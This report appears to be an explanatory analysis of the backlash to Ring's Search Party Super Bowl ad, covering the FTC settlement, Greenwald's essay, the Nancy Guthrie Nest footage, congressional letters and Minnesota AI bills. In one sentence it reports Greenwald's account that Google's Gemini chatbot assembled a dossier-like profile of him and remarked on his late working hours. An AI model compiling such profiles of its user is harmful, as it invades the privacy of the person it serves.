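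EFF made one prediction about Ring that came true. Before Community Requests launched, Siminoff told staff in a memo that Ring would become "AI first". EFF wrote that it feared this meant video analytics or face recognition. Within months, Ring announced Search Party and Familiar Faces. Ring had considered face recognition before. The Intercept (2019) reported on internal plans for neighbourhood "watch lists" that would alert owners when someone deemed suspicious appeared on camera. Other fears in the same EFF post, such as police using Ring to find people who have had abortions, concerned possible police conduct rather than future Ring products.

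### The Federal Trade Commission case

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, charged Ring in May 2023 with letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. According to its complaint, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms over several months, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring couldn't determine how many other employees had done something similar because it had no basic system for monitoring who watched what.

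The FTC also said weak account security had let hackers access the videos, live streams or profiles of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers spoke through the cameras, taunting children with racist slurs and threatening a family.

Ring settled the case for $5.8 million, to be used for customer refunds. In April 2024 the FTC announced 117,044 payments totaling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. The order also required Ring to tighten its security and to delete customer videos and face data it obtained before 2018, along with anything it had made from them.

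Because Ring settled, no court tested the allegations. The failures that the FTC dated occurred in 2019 or earlier. EFF cites the case mainly for the staff access, but the FTC's allegation that Ring used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent is more relevant to function creep, because customers had recorded those videos to protect their homes. The order's reference to face data also suggests that Ring had collected such data years before it offered Familiar Faces.

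### Present facts and predictions

Most of the experts' claims about what Ring does now are accurate, including those about Search Party's default setting, the face scans and the police requests. The ACLU was also right when it wrote in February that Ring could access most customers' recordings.

Some critics overstated what was already happening. EFF wrote that the Axon and Flock partnerships would help integrate Ring cameras into "police intelligence networks", but Axon receives only the clips that owners choose to send, and the Flock link never operated. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE* went further and said the Flock deal had made "every doorbell and porch a tool of ICE surveillance". That was at most a forecast of what the deal might have led to.

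The experts generally worded the claim that Ring's network will search for people as a prediction. EFF used the word "eventually", Stanley asked where else the power might go, and Scott spoke of what he feared Ring would do. GeekWire likewise said the concern was what the technology could be used for "down the road". But many viewers assumed that the feature could already identify people walking past, according to Axios. Ring told Axios that Search Party doesn't "track people", which corrects that assumption but doesn't address the experts' concerns about later versions.

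"Mass surveillance" is harder to assess because people use the phrase in two ways. If it means software routinely checking footage of streets where most people haven't agreed to this, Gilliard was describing something that already exists. But the phrase can also mean following particular people from camera to camera, which Search Party doesn't do. Much of the disagreement between Ring and its critics comes from each side using the definition that suits it.

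Criticism continued after Ring introduced default encryption. In October 2026 Fight for the Future called the change "absolutely a victory" for campaigners but still advised people to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween, citing Familiar Faces and the Axon partnership. The following month, in *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, Guariglia and Budington (2026) urged EFF's readers to think twice about Ring's latest product, a small drone that films inside the home. It flies preset paths and also launches when a sensor or alarm goes off.

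## Glenn Greenwald and other commentators: the ad as a sign of a surveillance state

Glenn Greenwald drew the broadest conclusion from the ad of any commentator. In 2013 he was one of the journalists who reported on documents about US government mass surveillance that former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In his February 2026 essay *Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest Unwittingly Reveal the Severity*, Greenwald argued that Ring's ad and a kidnapping case in Arizona had together exposed a domestic surveillance system that the state and large companies run together.

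Greenwald writes that the ad "manipulatively exploited people's love of dogs" so that viewers would overlook what Amazon was promoting. He also discusses the ad's graphic of cameras searching across a neighbourhood. Many owners thought they had bought a security system for their own home, he says, and were shocked to learn that their camera could join countless others in a "surveillance dragnet" covering a neighbourhood, a city or even a state.

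This is the most convincing part of the essay, because it helps explain why people reacted in February to a feature Ring announced in September. Siminoff told David Pogue that Ring had sent several emails about Search Party to tens of millions of customers and got no pushback. He meant this as a defence, but it also fits Greenwald's account, in which owners learned something from a few seconds of animation that they hadn't learned from the emails. The city-wide and state-wide dragnets are Greenwald's extrapolation, since Ring limits each search to the area around the dog's home.

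Greenwald wrongly wrote that Search Party was available only to those who "opt-in". *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026), an EFF statement he quotes, points out that it was on by default. He may have confused scanning with sharing a clip, which does need the owner's approval. The mistake understates his case, because many of the owners he describes had never chosen to join the network.

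The essay also groups Ring with other threats to privacy, including the data company Palantir's federal contracts, facial recognition at airports and by immigration agents on the street, and Google's Gemini chatbot. Greenwald says he stopped using Gemini after it assembled something like a dossier on him and remarked on his late working hours. He thinks security agencies and technology companies expected the anger over Snowden's documents to fade, and that so far they have been right. Most of these examples don't involve doorbell cameras, and his main evidence that home cameras serve the state is the Arizona case.

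### The Nancy Guthrie footage

Nancy Guthrie, who is 84, disappeared from her home near Tucson on 1 February 2026, a week before the Super Bowl, without her phone or essential medicines. Someone disabled her Google Nest doorbell camera at 1:47 that morning. According to NPR's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026), the county sheriff, Chris Nanos, said the camera's software later detected motion but no video survived, because Guthrie had no paid subscription and newer data had overwritten the footage. Two days after Ring's ad, the FBI released video of a masked, armed person at her door, which it said came from "residual data located in backend systems".

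Greenwald wrote that even professional privacy advocates had believed that Nest cameras without a subscription had no connection to Google's servers. If so, they were mistaken, because Google stores a short video history in the cloud for non-paying users. Tuohy (2026), in *Why ‘deleted’ doesn’t mean gone*, explained that older Nest models upload clips of up to five minutes, which the user can watch for three hours, while the newest ones offer ten-second clips for six hours. The upload was therefore ordinary. But more than three hours passed before anyone reported Guthrie missing, and it was surprising that Google could still find the video days later.

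Security experts offered two explanations. Alex Stamos told CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered* that storage systems often delete lazily. They mark a file for deletion, but the data may remain for days until something else needs the space. Patrick Jackson, the chief technology officer of the privacy company Disconnect, suggested that Google might deliberately keep a clip when a camera detects tampering and then goes offline. (Greenwald quotes Jackson too, but calls him Patrick Johnson and makes him a chief executive.)

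Greenwald's argument would be much stronger if Jackson were right, because Google would then be quietly setting aside footage that police might want. The public evidence favours Stamos. The FBI called the data residual, and *Google’s breakthrough in the Nancy Guthrie case is raising uncomfortable questions* (Lutz, 2026) cited a CNN report that the recovery took several days and that investigators did not know whether it would work. Google could presumably have found a specially tagged clip faster. But the company told reporters only that it was assisting the investigation, so outsiders cannot rule out Jackson's version.

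Greenwald is right that Google's terms protected the company and that few customers read them. Nest's *Frequently asked questions about privacy* warns that after a customer deletes an account, "backup copies may linger for some time". Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026) noted that the three-hour limit covers only what the customer can see. Google does not publish how long its own systems may hold the video. Even a careful reader could misunderstand when a camera is recording or sending video. Google promises a "clear visual indicator", such as a green light, when a camera is on and sending video. But *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) reported that, under Google's privacy policy, cameras can record while offline and users may not see an indicator when the footage goes to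 Google.

Patel said investigators had carried out lawful searches. US law lets a company hand over recordings without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. 9to5Google (2022) described this rule in connection with Nest cameras. The abduction of an elderly woman who needed medicine would surely qualify.

Investigators used the video to describe the suspect as a man of average build, about 5 feet 9 or 10 inches tall, with a 25-litre backpack from a brand that only Walmart sells, according to Michigan Public's *FBI releases description of suspect, increases reward in Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). The FBI had received more than 13,000 tips that month, though not necessarily because of the video. At the start of November, nine months after Guthrie disappeared, the authorities had still not named a main suspect or person of interest, according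 to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

The Guthrie case and the ad have less in common than Greenwald suggests. In Tucson, investigators wanted video from one camera, at the victim's own door, and nobody used AI to search a neighbourhood. Search Party checks many cameras for a dog, without involving the police. In both cases, though, a company stores the video on its servers and can use it in ways the owner did not expect. That supports Greenwald's claim that owners have less control than they think. His larger claim, about a joint system of state and corporate surveillance, would need evidence that the government gets such footage routinely. Nick Barreiro, a forensic analyst whom Tuohy interviewed, thought Google would "absolutely not" do this in a typical case. Jackson expected the publicity to bring Google many more requests from police, which would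 make Greenwald's description more accurate over time.

Ring said its own cameras were different. A spokesperson told Tuohy that customers had asked for help getting deleted videos back, "but it's gone". No outsider appears to have checked this claim. Siminoff said on Fox Business that Ring stores nothing for people without a subscription and that he knew this because he had built the systems with his team, according to TheBlaze's *Leaked founder email says the quiet part out loud*. If he is right, a Ring doorbell without a subscription would have protected Guthrie's privacy better than her Nest did, but the FBI would have had no video of the intruder on her porch.

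### Whether trading privacy for security is ever worthwhile

Greenwald calls such footage "of great value" to the family and to investigators. He accepts that giving up privacy may improve security, just as warrantless searches would help police catch more criminals. But he argues that the United States rests on the premise that "those trade-offs are never worthwhile". He quotes Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death" in support, though he acknowledges that Henry may never have said it.

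Taken literally, the claim is wrong about American law, which often makes such trades, with conditions. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it lets police search a home if they can show a judge probable cause. The emergency rule for recordings is another conditional trade. Henry's line is also a poor guide to this case, because he was saying what he would risk for his own liberty. The person in danger in Tucson was someone else, and she could not say whether she would rather have her privacy or be found.

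Read more charitably, Greenwald may have no objection to searches that a judge approves, since he writes of "relinquishing core civil liberties" and his own example is a search without a warrant. That principle is much easier to accept, but it may no longer be a reason to object to the recovery of the Guthrie video. If the FBI had proper legal authority, as Patel said, nobody gave up a core liberty when Google handed over the video. Greenwald would have to object instead that Google kept the data for so long without saying so, a problem that rules on disclosure and retention could fix.

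The best argument for an absolute position is Hartzog and colleagues' point about privacy nicks. Anyone asked to weigh a kidnapped woman against a few seconds of old video will choose the woman, and such choices add up. But this danger calls for firm conditions, not necessarily a ban. The law could, for example, cap how long a company keeps video that its customer can no longer see, and require a warrant outside emergencies.

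Some privacy advocates already take a similar position. Michelle Dahl, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Riddle and Liedtke that she was glad of any information that might help find Guthrie, but that people "should absolutely be alarmed" about how it came to light. One X user whom Lutz quotes called the recovery fortunate but objected that Google records everything and "I just don't have access unless I pay". *Privacy vs. security* (2026), a post on the Market Design blog, predicts that the search for a balance will continue. It also notes, as Greenwald does not, that citizens use cameras to watch government agents, so cameras can protect liberty as well as threaten it.

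### Critics on the right and left

The ad drew similar criticism from the right and the left. Mediaite's *‘Dystopian’ Super Bowl Ad for Ring Camera Gets Bipartisan Blowback* collected reactions from the night of the game. Stephen L. Miller, a conservative commentator, called the ad "propaganda for mass surveillance", and the Republican strategist Brady Smith found it "awfully dystopian". Brad Lander, a Democrat and former New York City comptroller, warned that "they can do this to anyone" and called that terrifying. *The “Search Party” Backfire* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, described a "bipartisan privacy reckoning" in Minnesota.

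The differences are clearer in longer articles. In the Western Journal's *Ring Doorbell Camera Ad Asks Users to Opt In to Mass Surveillance*, the conservative columnist C. Douglas Golden called the ad "privatized Big Brother through emotional blackmail". He was annoyed by all of the evening's AI commercials, which he thought treated anyone with doubts about the technology as a crank. He complained that AI companies make customers the product, as free services were said to do, but also charge them. This fits Search Party fairly well, since owners pay for the cameras and storage that make the network useful to Ring. His headline, however, repeats Greenwald's mistake about opting in.

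TheBlaze, another conservative outlet, had once defended Ring cameras. When Wired advised against them, partly over racial profiling, TheBlaze's *Wired magazine recommends against the use of Ring cameras for home security* attributed the advice to "the left's resentment of effective means for curbing crime". After the Super Bowl, its technology writer Zach Laidlaw told readers to turn off Search Party or take the camera off the front door. He predicted that Ring would search first for criminals and then for private citizens, and treated Siminoff's leaked email as proof. Like Golden, he thought Ring was using live video, but Search Party checks recorded clips.

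TheBlaze's earlier article defended a homeowner's right to identify a burglar, and its later one objected to a company searching everybody's cameras at once. A conservative can consistently hold both views, although the articles appear to conflict.

Critics on the left more often object to what police do with footage, even when the homeowner provides it willingly. Nelson of WeRateDogs worried about immigration agents. An essay in The Avery Review on "platform policing" argued that AI policing systems perpetuate old biases, and noted that Flock's lookup tool shares data with 4,800 law enforcement agencies. That evidence concerns licence-plate readers, but the objection would apply equally to doorbell footage that an owner volunteered.

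The two sides would probably disagree about what Ring should do next. If Ring scrapped Search Party and kept Community Requests, many of TheBlaze's readers might be satisfied, but critics of police surveillance would still have their main complaint. OutKick celebrated the Flock cancellation as the end of Ring's "state surveillance program", although Search Party carried on as before. Greenwald thought the cancellation had stopped Amazon, at least for now, from sending users' data to a police surveillance firm, but clips that owners share with police still go to Axon.

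### Commentators who were less alarmed

Few commentators defended the ad outright. Quartz called it a "Rorschach test" for whether people think Ring sells comfort or control. In a sympathetic interview by Pogue, Ring's founder, Siminoff, blamed a general fear of AI. The Debrief's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Revealed How Comfortable—and Uncomfortable—We’ve Become* reported that some people on social media defended Search Party as neighbours solving a problem together, but the only defender it quoted was Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

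The Debrief's Tim McMillan, a retired law enforcement executive, also made the best point against the critics. He noted that many of them carry phones that constantly generate location data and post about their lives on platforms that log what they do. He concluded that the ad had exposed an existing, growing discomfort with surveillance more than it had introduced anything new.

McMillan is probably right about the inconsistency, but that doesn't make the critics wrong about Ring. People may have accepted phone tracking because they never saw it drawn on a map, which is how Greenwald explains why they objected so little to doorbell cameras for years. A phone also mostly tracks its buyer, who gets something in return, whereas doorbell cameras raise the collective problem that Solove described.

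## What lawmakers demanded of Amazon

Within three weeks of the game, two Democrats in Congress had written to Amazon with complaints. Senator Edward Markey wanted the company to end facial recognition on its doorbells, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted explanations and internal documents. Neither clearly asked Ring to end Search Party. State lawmakers in Minnesota promoted five bills on artificial intelligence a month after the game, and at least one writer credited the ad with prompting them.

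### Markey's demand to end Familiar Faces

On 9 February, the day after the game, Markey wrote, "This definitely isn't about dogs — it's about mass surveillance," in a post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site. He had been writing to Amazon about Ring since 2019, when he raised concerns about its partnerships with more than 400 police departments. In October 2025, before the ad aired, he had already urged the company not to go ahead with Familiar Faces.

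Senator Markey repeated his demand on 11 February in a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy. He summed up the public's message as "Get this creepy technology away from our homes" and called on Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces immediately. In the letter's last request, he urged Amazon "once again" to discontinue "these dangerous features", a plural that could include Search Party. But his earlier request had concerned only facial recognition. The press release from Senator Markey's office (2026) also names only Familiar Faces, and Fortune (2026) reported the demand the same way. On that reading, Amazon could have met the demand and kept Search Party running.

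Markey treated viewers' anger about the dog search as an objection to the technology that makes Familiar Faces possible, because both features depend on software that recognises what is in an image. He wrote that the technology behind Search Party "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans", and Ring had already released a feature that identifies humans, though the ad did not mention it.

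He gave no technical evidence for "just as easily". Even if he is right, his argument is stronger against combining the two features than against Familiar Faces alone, which doesn't search a neighbourhood. His better argument, which has little to do with the ad, is that Familiar Faces scans people who never agreed to it. In its November 2025 answers to him, Amazon described no way for passers-by to refuse.

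Markey focused on the feature that can identify a person, which is a reasonable priority, but he made no specific request about Search Party's default setting, which had annoyed many owners.

### How many police agencies use Neighbors

Markey also wrote in his letter that the number of law enforcement agencies on Ring's Neighbors Public Safety Service, which lets agencies post in the Neighbors app, grew from 2,161 in 2022 to 2,723 in late 2025. That is a 26% increase.

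The later figure is Amazon's count of police departments alone. Amazon also listed 626 fire departments, 43 animal services, 27 agencies that deal with problems such as homelessness and addiction, and 157 others, including neighbourhood associations and theatre groups. Altogether, 3,576 organisations were using the service.

This growth measures the service's reach, though Markey put it on a list of "glaring privacy failures". Joining the service doesn't give a department access to anyone's video, and for about 20 months of the period Ring offered police no tool for requesting it through Neighbors. Amazon's answers to Markey didn't include the number of requests police send or the share of owners who respond, which would be much better measures of how Ring footage reaches investigators.

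### "A good first step"

Ring cancelled the Flock deal the day after Markey sent his letter. In a statement on 13 February, Markey called the decision "a good first step" and said Amazon must now end facial recognition in its doorbells, "full stop" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He attributed the change to the backlash and to his own years of oversight.

The backlash may well have contributed to the end of Ring's partnership with Flock, although Ring gave a different reason. There is less reason to think Markey's letter did, because it didn't mention Flock. Markey wanted Amazon to remove Familiar Faces, which is still on Ring's list of features.

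### Krishnamoorthi's seven requests

Krishnamoorthi, who represents an Illinois district, wrote to Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, on 26 February. He made seven requests and gave Ring until 12 March to respond.

| Subject | Requests | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of video | 1–3 | How Ring collects, classifies and tracks recordings, including for Search Party; what personal information it stores and whether it trains AI on it; its policies on storage and outside access, including whether police need a warrant |
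| Identifying people | 4 | Documents and communications about using Search Party or other camera features to identify individuals, including to fight crime |
| Flock Safety | 5 | What footage and data Ring shares with Flock, and what Flock may do with it |
| Government agencies | 6–7 | How Ring responds to requests from immigration agencies, postal inspectors and other law enforcement; any contracts or agreements with government agencies |

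The fourth request is the most important because it is for records of Ring's internal discussions. It would cover Siminoff's leaked email to staff, which Krishnamoorthi cites, and any plans that followed from it. Ring could answer much of the first three requests by copying from its help pages.

Amazon had already answered parts of the list. It told Markey in November 2025 that Ring has no mechanism for giving police access to live video. It also said that Ring notifies an account owner before disclosing information in response to a legal demand, unless the law forbids this or there is a clear indication of illegal conduct involving Ring's products. But when Markey asked whether the company shares biometric data with law enforcement, including the Department of Homeland Security, Amazon referred him to its published guidelines. That department includes both immigration agencies Krishnamoorthi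 named, so his last two requests would have made it harder for Amazon to answer this way.

Krishnamoorthi asked what footage and data "is shared" with Flock, even though he acknowledged that Ring had cancelled the partnership. Both companies had said that Flock never received any customer video. Before the ad aired, he was already investigating how authorities had used Flock's technology to get around state laws on reproductive and immigrant rights. He cited a case in which Texas authorities used Flock's network of 83,000 cameras, including some in states that protect abortion access, to search for a woman who had had an abortion.

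The letter contains several mistakes. Krishnamoorthi wrote that Ring unveiled Search Party a few months after announcing the Flock deal, but Search Party came about two weeks before the deal. He may have been counting from the Super Bowl. He described a "24/7 surveillance network" of cameras that are "constantly recording", but Search Party checks only motion-triggered clips. He also quoted an explanation as if it came from the commercial, though his own footnote cites Ring's help page. This last mistake matters a little because the ad left out the quoted passage's point that camera owners can choose whether to share a clip.

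None of this makes the requests less reasonable. A company looking for reasons to dismiss the letter would have found some, though.

### What a member of the minority can compel

Krishnamoorthi could not force Ring to answer because Republicans held the House majority and so chaired its committees. He was the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on health care and financial services.

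His letter cites House Rule X, which allows the Oversight Committee to investigate "any matter" at "any time". That power belongs to the committee. To compel a company to hand over documents, a House committee or subcommittee has to issue a subpoena, either by a vote of its members or through a chair to whom the committee has delegated the power. A ranking member acting alone can do neither, so Ring faced no legal penalty for missing the March deadline. (Krishnamoorthi also cited another committee's authority over federal elections, which has no obvious connection with doorbells and may be left over from a different letter.)

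He had other options. A ranking member can publish a letter, and *Krishnamoorthi Raises Alarm Over Ring’s New AI “Search Party” Feature* (2026), from Congressman Krishnamoorthi's office, made one public the next day. He can question witnesses if the chair holds a hearing. He can also propose a subpoena and try to win over a few members of the majority, which occasionally works. In July 2025 a Democrat on another Oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and several Republicans voted with her.

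Federal law also lets any seven members of the Oversight Committee request information from government agencies, although the courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request. The law doesn't apply to private companies, but Democrats could use it to ask the immigration agencies about contracts with Ring, the subject of Krishnamoorthi's seventh request to Amazon.

Krishnamoorthi sent copies of his letter to James Comer and Glenn Grothman, the Republicans who chaired the full committee and the subcommittee. Neither signed it, though either's signature would have given the requests far more weight. Krishnamoorthi had been in a stronger position when he wrote to Amazon about Ring in February 2020, because Democrats controlled the House and he chaired a subcommittee.

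Markey, a minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee, had the same problem. Supporters of both parties criticized the ad, but no Republican in Congress appears to have made a formal demand of Amazon over it. The Democrats who sent letters couldn't issue a subpoena at the time without Republican help.

### No published reply

Amazon and Ring do not appear to have replied publicly to either letter, and neither lawmaker appears to have released a reply. Amazon may have answered privately.

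The lack of a public reply means less in Markey's case. His October 2025 letter contained a long list of questions. Amazon answered it in about three weeks, and Markey published the findings in December. In February he asked no questions and set no deadline, so Amazon could do little except agree or refuse, and it refused by keeping Familiar Faces.

Nearly nine months after Krishnamoorthi's deadline, the public has seen none of the specific items he requested. Siminoff defended Search Party in interviews, but there he could choose what to disclose. The internal documents would show whether the company's private plans match what he has told reporters.

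### The Minnesota package

The claim that the ad led to legislation comes from Ella Stromberg's *The “Search Party” Backfire*, which says that a bipartisan group of Minnesota lawmakers introduced five bills "in response" to the controversy. The two leading sponsors were state senators Erin Maye Quade, of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (Minnesota's Democrats), and Eric Lucero, a Republican. *Minnesota Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Dubensky, 2026) reports that the group argued AI was developing in harmful and unconstitutional ways. They presented the bills at a news conference on 9 March.

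| Bill | What it would do | Result in the 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| SF 1120 | Ban reverse warrants, which make companies identify everyone who was in a certain place or searched for a certain term | Negotiators left it out of the final public safety bill |
| SF 1856 | Bar health insurers from using AI to deny care | Became law as part of a larger commerce bill |
| SF 1857 | Keep under-18s off conversational AI chatbots | Failed in negotiations between the chambers |
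| SF 1886 | Require companies to disclose when a person is communicating with AI | Did not pass |
| SF 3098 | Ban the use of AI to change prices in real time | Did not get out of committee |

No bill in the package regulates doorbell cameras, and only the first, a ban on reverse warrants, is mainly about surveillance. Police name a suspect or a place to search in an ordinary warrant, but with a reverse warrant they start from a place and time, or from a search term, and ask a company such as Google which users match. CBS News' *Minnesota bill says warrants that let police sweep up data* reported that the ban would cover keyword searches and location data from GPS, phone towers and Wi-Fi.

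Like a reverse warrant, Search Party goes through data from many uninvolved people to find a match. But the bill would have restricted government agencies, not Ring. Police could still have sent Community Requests, because owners answer those voluntarily. Stromberg noted that Minnesota has no law to stop companies from sharing home video with third parties or the government, and the package would not have added one.

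### Whether the ad prompted the bills

The dates rule out the simplest version of Stromberg's claim. The reverse-warrant ban reached the Senate on 6 February 2025, a year before the ad, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 1120* (2025). The chatbot bill followed on 24 February (FastDemocracy's *SF 1857*, 2025) and the pricing bill on 27 March (track.mn's *SF3098*, 2025). Stromberg's own footnotes cite all five as 2025 bills. A bill text from the Minnesota Legislature shows that lawmakers had proposed a similar ban on reverse-location searches in the previous legislature.

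The sponsors gave other reasons for reviving old bills, although the ad could still have prompted them. In MPR News' *Slate of bills looking to regulate AI introduced at Minnesota Capitol* (2026), Maye Quade cited "AI psychosis", AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the deaths of children, and constant data surveillance. Lucero complained that the law was not keeping up with technology. FOX 9's *MN lawmakers introduce AI regulations aimed at protecting children, curtailing surveillance* described children's use of chatbots as a major concern at the news conference and did not mention Ring.

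The legislative calendar is another explanation for the timing. Minnesota's legislature works in two-year cycles, and its 2026 session began on 17 February, nine days after the Super Bowl. Bills left over from 2025 were due for attention then anyway.

Minnesotans also had a more immediate reason to worry about surveillance that winter. ACLU of Minnesota's *2026 Legislative Session Report* (2026) describes Operation Metro Surge, which sent thousands of federal immigration agents into the state. In January, agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The group wrote that immigration enforcement often relies on licence-plate readers, facial recognition and reverse warrants, and it revised its session agenda accordingly. The report criticises Flock but doesn't mention Ring or the ad.

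The ad may have made some legislators and voters more receptive to the surveillance bill, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the immigration operation better explains the urgency. Stromberg's description of the ad as a rare moment when the public could see how much surveillance was possible is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the legislature acted because of the ad.

### Police objections and the final votes

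The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension opposed the reverse-warrant ban. In a 5 March letter to lawmakers, Superintendent Drew Evans predicted "a major detrimental effect on public safety" and said reverse-location data had recently saved lives. Jay Henthorne, president of the state police chiefs' association, compared the data to a tip about where to look next. He said investigators use reverse warrants when they have no suspect, and need probable cause and a judge's signature to get them.

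Both organisations thought the ban was too broad. Its only exception was for a "sudden emergency", and it would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation if police obtained their data unlawfully. But Evans and Henthorne's association said they were willing to negotiate.

Maye Quade cited figures showing that reverse-location warrants in Minnesota rose from 22 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Those figures are old and reflect the kind of requests Google received before it deleted the location histories on its servers or moved them to users' devices. The BCA told MinnPost, a Minnesota news site, that it doesn't store warrant records in a way that shows how many of these warrants police have used recently. Legislators therefore had to weigh the ban without knowing how often it would affect an investigation.

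The objection that such warrants expose innocent people applies even if police rarely use them. Lucero called them "the antithesis" of the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to specify what police will search. Henthorne's comparison with a tip is not quite right, because a person who phones in a tip doesn't first hand over the movements of everyone nearby.

The ban got further than many bills in a session when the House was tied 67–67. Minnesota Legislature's *HF 103* (2025) shows that a House committee approved a companion bill and sent it to a second committee in March. The Senate Judiciary Committee set the original bill aside on 9 March, but the proposal survived in a Senate bill. The Senate passed its public safety package 52–13 on 21 April, according to Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4760* (2026).

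Seven negotiators from the two chambers met on 8 May to agree on a final text. Session Daily's *‘One and done’* reported that they finished in just over two hours and left out the ban. Sandra Feist, the DFL representative who sponsored the House version, said she was disappointed. The package then passed 57–9 in the Senate and 100–32 in the House, according to Session Daily's *Public safety policy package heads for governor's desk*.

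No ban became law, though the ACLU of Minnesota's report is confusing on this point. In its opening letter, the group's policy counsel writes that Minnesota became the first legislative body to "pass a prohibition" on such warrants. The report's later list of results mentions only that the bill reached the conference committee, which matches the official record.

Only the package's limit on health insurers became law, and the state's doctors supported it. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 27 May as part of a commerce bill, according to Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026). Insurers may still use AI to approve care, but a licensed physician must make any decision to refuse it. Citizen Portal's AI-written meeting summary, *Conference committee rejects several Senate provisions on pet stores* (2026), says the chatbot restrictions failed because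 too few House negotiators supported them. One chair thought they would be hard to enforce. The pricing bill was still in committee when PRIA's *Prohibition from using artificial intelligence to dynamically set product prices* last recorded its status.

### The plate-reader bill

A separate Minnesota bill was more closely related to the argument over Ring and Flock. DFL Representative Brad Tabke wanted tighter rules for automated licence-plate readers. MinneapoliMedia's *At the Edge of Surveillance* (2026) reported that the bill stalled in a House committee on a 7–7 party-line vote.

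Proposals described by the Minnesota House of Representatives would have required police to destroy license plate data within 48 hours, instead of the current 60 days, unless they needed it for an active criminal investigation. Agencies outside Minnesota, including federal ones, would have needed a warrant or court order to see the data. One sponsor called Flock a threat to privacy and promised to bring the bill back in 2027.

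Republicans were more willing to join the campaign against reverse warrants than to restrict plate readers, even though both let police look through records of people they don't suspect of anything. That difference may matter less in the next session, which begins on 12 January 2027. The DFL won a 77–57 House majority in November, so it will no longer need Republican votes to get a plate-reader bill through a House committee.

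## Ring and Amazon's defence: the camera owner decides

Amazon publicly defended Search Party to customers and reporters, not to Congress, first in a post by Jassy and then in a month of interviews with Siminoff. Both men argued that the feature only makes a suggestion, and that the camera's owner decides how to respond.

### Jassy's post and Siminoff's interviews

In his post on X, which PetaPixel quoted at length, Jassy wrote that millions of dogs go missing in the United States every year and that the options for finding them are "often painfully limited". He said that nearby "participating" cameras look for matches, and that an owner whose camera finds one "can choose to share the video". The Daily Dot quoted another part, in which he said the feature would matter to many families in a country with roughly 90 million dogs.

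The post mentioned the camera owner's choice, which the ad had left out. But "participating" suggests that owners have opted in, when cameras take part unless their owners opt out.

Siminoff told ABC News Live on 10 February that he "didn't expect the reaction" but understood the concerns, Good Morning America reported. He then spoke to CNN, NBC, Fox and The New York Times. Holman (2026), who interviewed him for the Times, called the interviews an apology tour, "or maybe an explanation tour". The second name fits better, since he apologised for little beyond one image. Davia Temin, a corporate crisis strategist, told Holman that a chief executive who wants to give consumers as much control as possible is "as healthy as it gets", but she was judging the message rather than how much control Ring's customers have.

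### The case for leaving it to the owner

In *Ring's Jamie Siminoff has been trying to calm privacy fears*, Siminoff told TechCrunch that he had always thought of each home as a node its owner controls. In his view, when something happens nearby, each household can choose whether to cooperate with its neighbours.

Siminoff's main argument is that no clip leaves an owner's account through Search Party unless the owner sends it. "It's your camera. It's your data. You're controlling it," he told Pogue. That is accurate for Search Party and Community Requests, but warrants and emergency requests from police are exceptions to the owner's control. He said the emergencies were very rare but wouldn't say how rare.

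He also stressed that an owner who ignores an alert loses nothing. He told TechCrunch that doing nothing counts as opting out and that nobody else involved finds out. In AARP's *Have Fido or Sparkles Gone Missing?*, he said that asking owners "Do you want to?" was "really a big part of the invention". Owners have more protection than they would if a neighbour asked at the front door, because they can refuse without the neighbour ever knowing there was a clip.

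Siminoff told TechCrunch that responding to an alert is "no different than finding a dog in your backyard", reading the collar and deciding whether to call the number. The comparison fits the alert but leaves out the scan that precedes it. A person who finds a dog in the yard has already seen it, whereas Ring's software searches an owner's recordings because somebody else asked, before the owner has decided anything. Sharing a clip is also more public than phoning one household, because the clip appears under the lost-dog notice, where other neighbours can watch it.

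Some of the coverage described Search Party as opt-in, which is true of sharing footage but not of scanning it. Newser's *Leaked Ring Email* (2026) summarised Siminoff as saying that Search Party uses only clips from owners who opt in, and TechCrunch referred to Ring's "opt-in framework".

There is a good practical reason for the software to check footage before the owner does. Chris, a camera owner in Lehigh Acres, Florida, told Amazon that people who haven't seen a notice don't check their cameras "every time something runs past the front". Julie Castle, who runs the Best Friends Animal Society, a Ring partner, told AARP that around 70% of lost dogs stay within a few blocks of home, so nearby cameras are a sensible place to search. A neighbour who finds the dog can also keep it out of a crowded shelter, which may hold it for only three to five days.

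This defence does not explain why the search has to be on by default. Owners could opt in once in advance, and the software could still search their footage before they decide whether to share it. Evelyn Ackley, who runs the volunteers at a New Jersey animal shelter and has not worked directly with Ring, told AARP she would join "in a hot minute" if she could opt in. Ring would probably answer that far fewer people would get around to opting in, so searches would cover fewer cameras and find fewer dogs.

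Siminoff also argued that Ring had hidden nothing, since its announcement and emails the previous autumn had drawn no protest. "We were banging pots outside of our window on this!" he told Pogue. This is a fair reply to accusations of secrecy, but weaker evidence that people approved, because the emails went only to Ring's customers. The Super Bowl ad also reached millions of people who own no Ring camera but walk past other people's.

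### How many dogs Search Party has found

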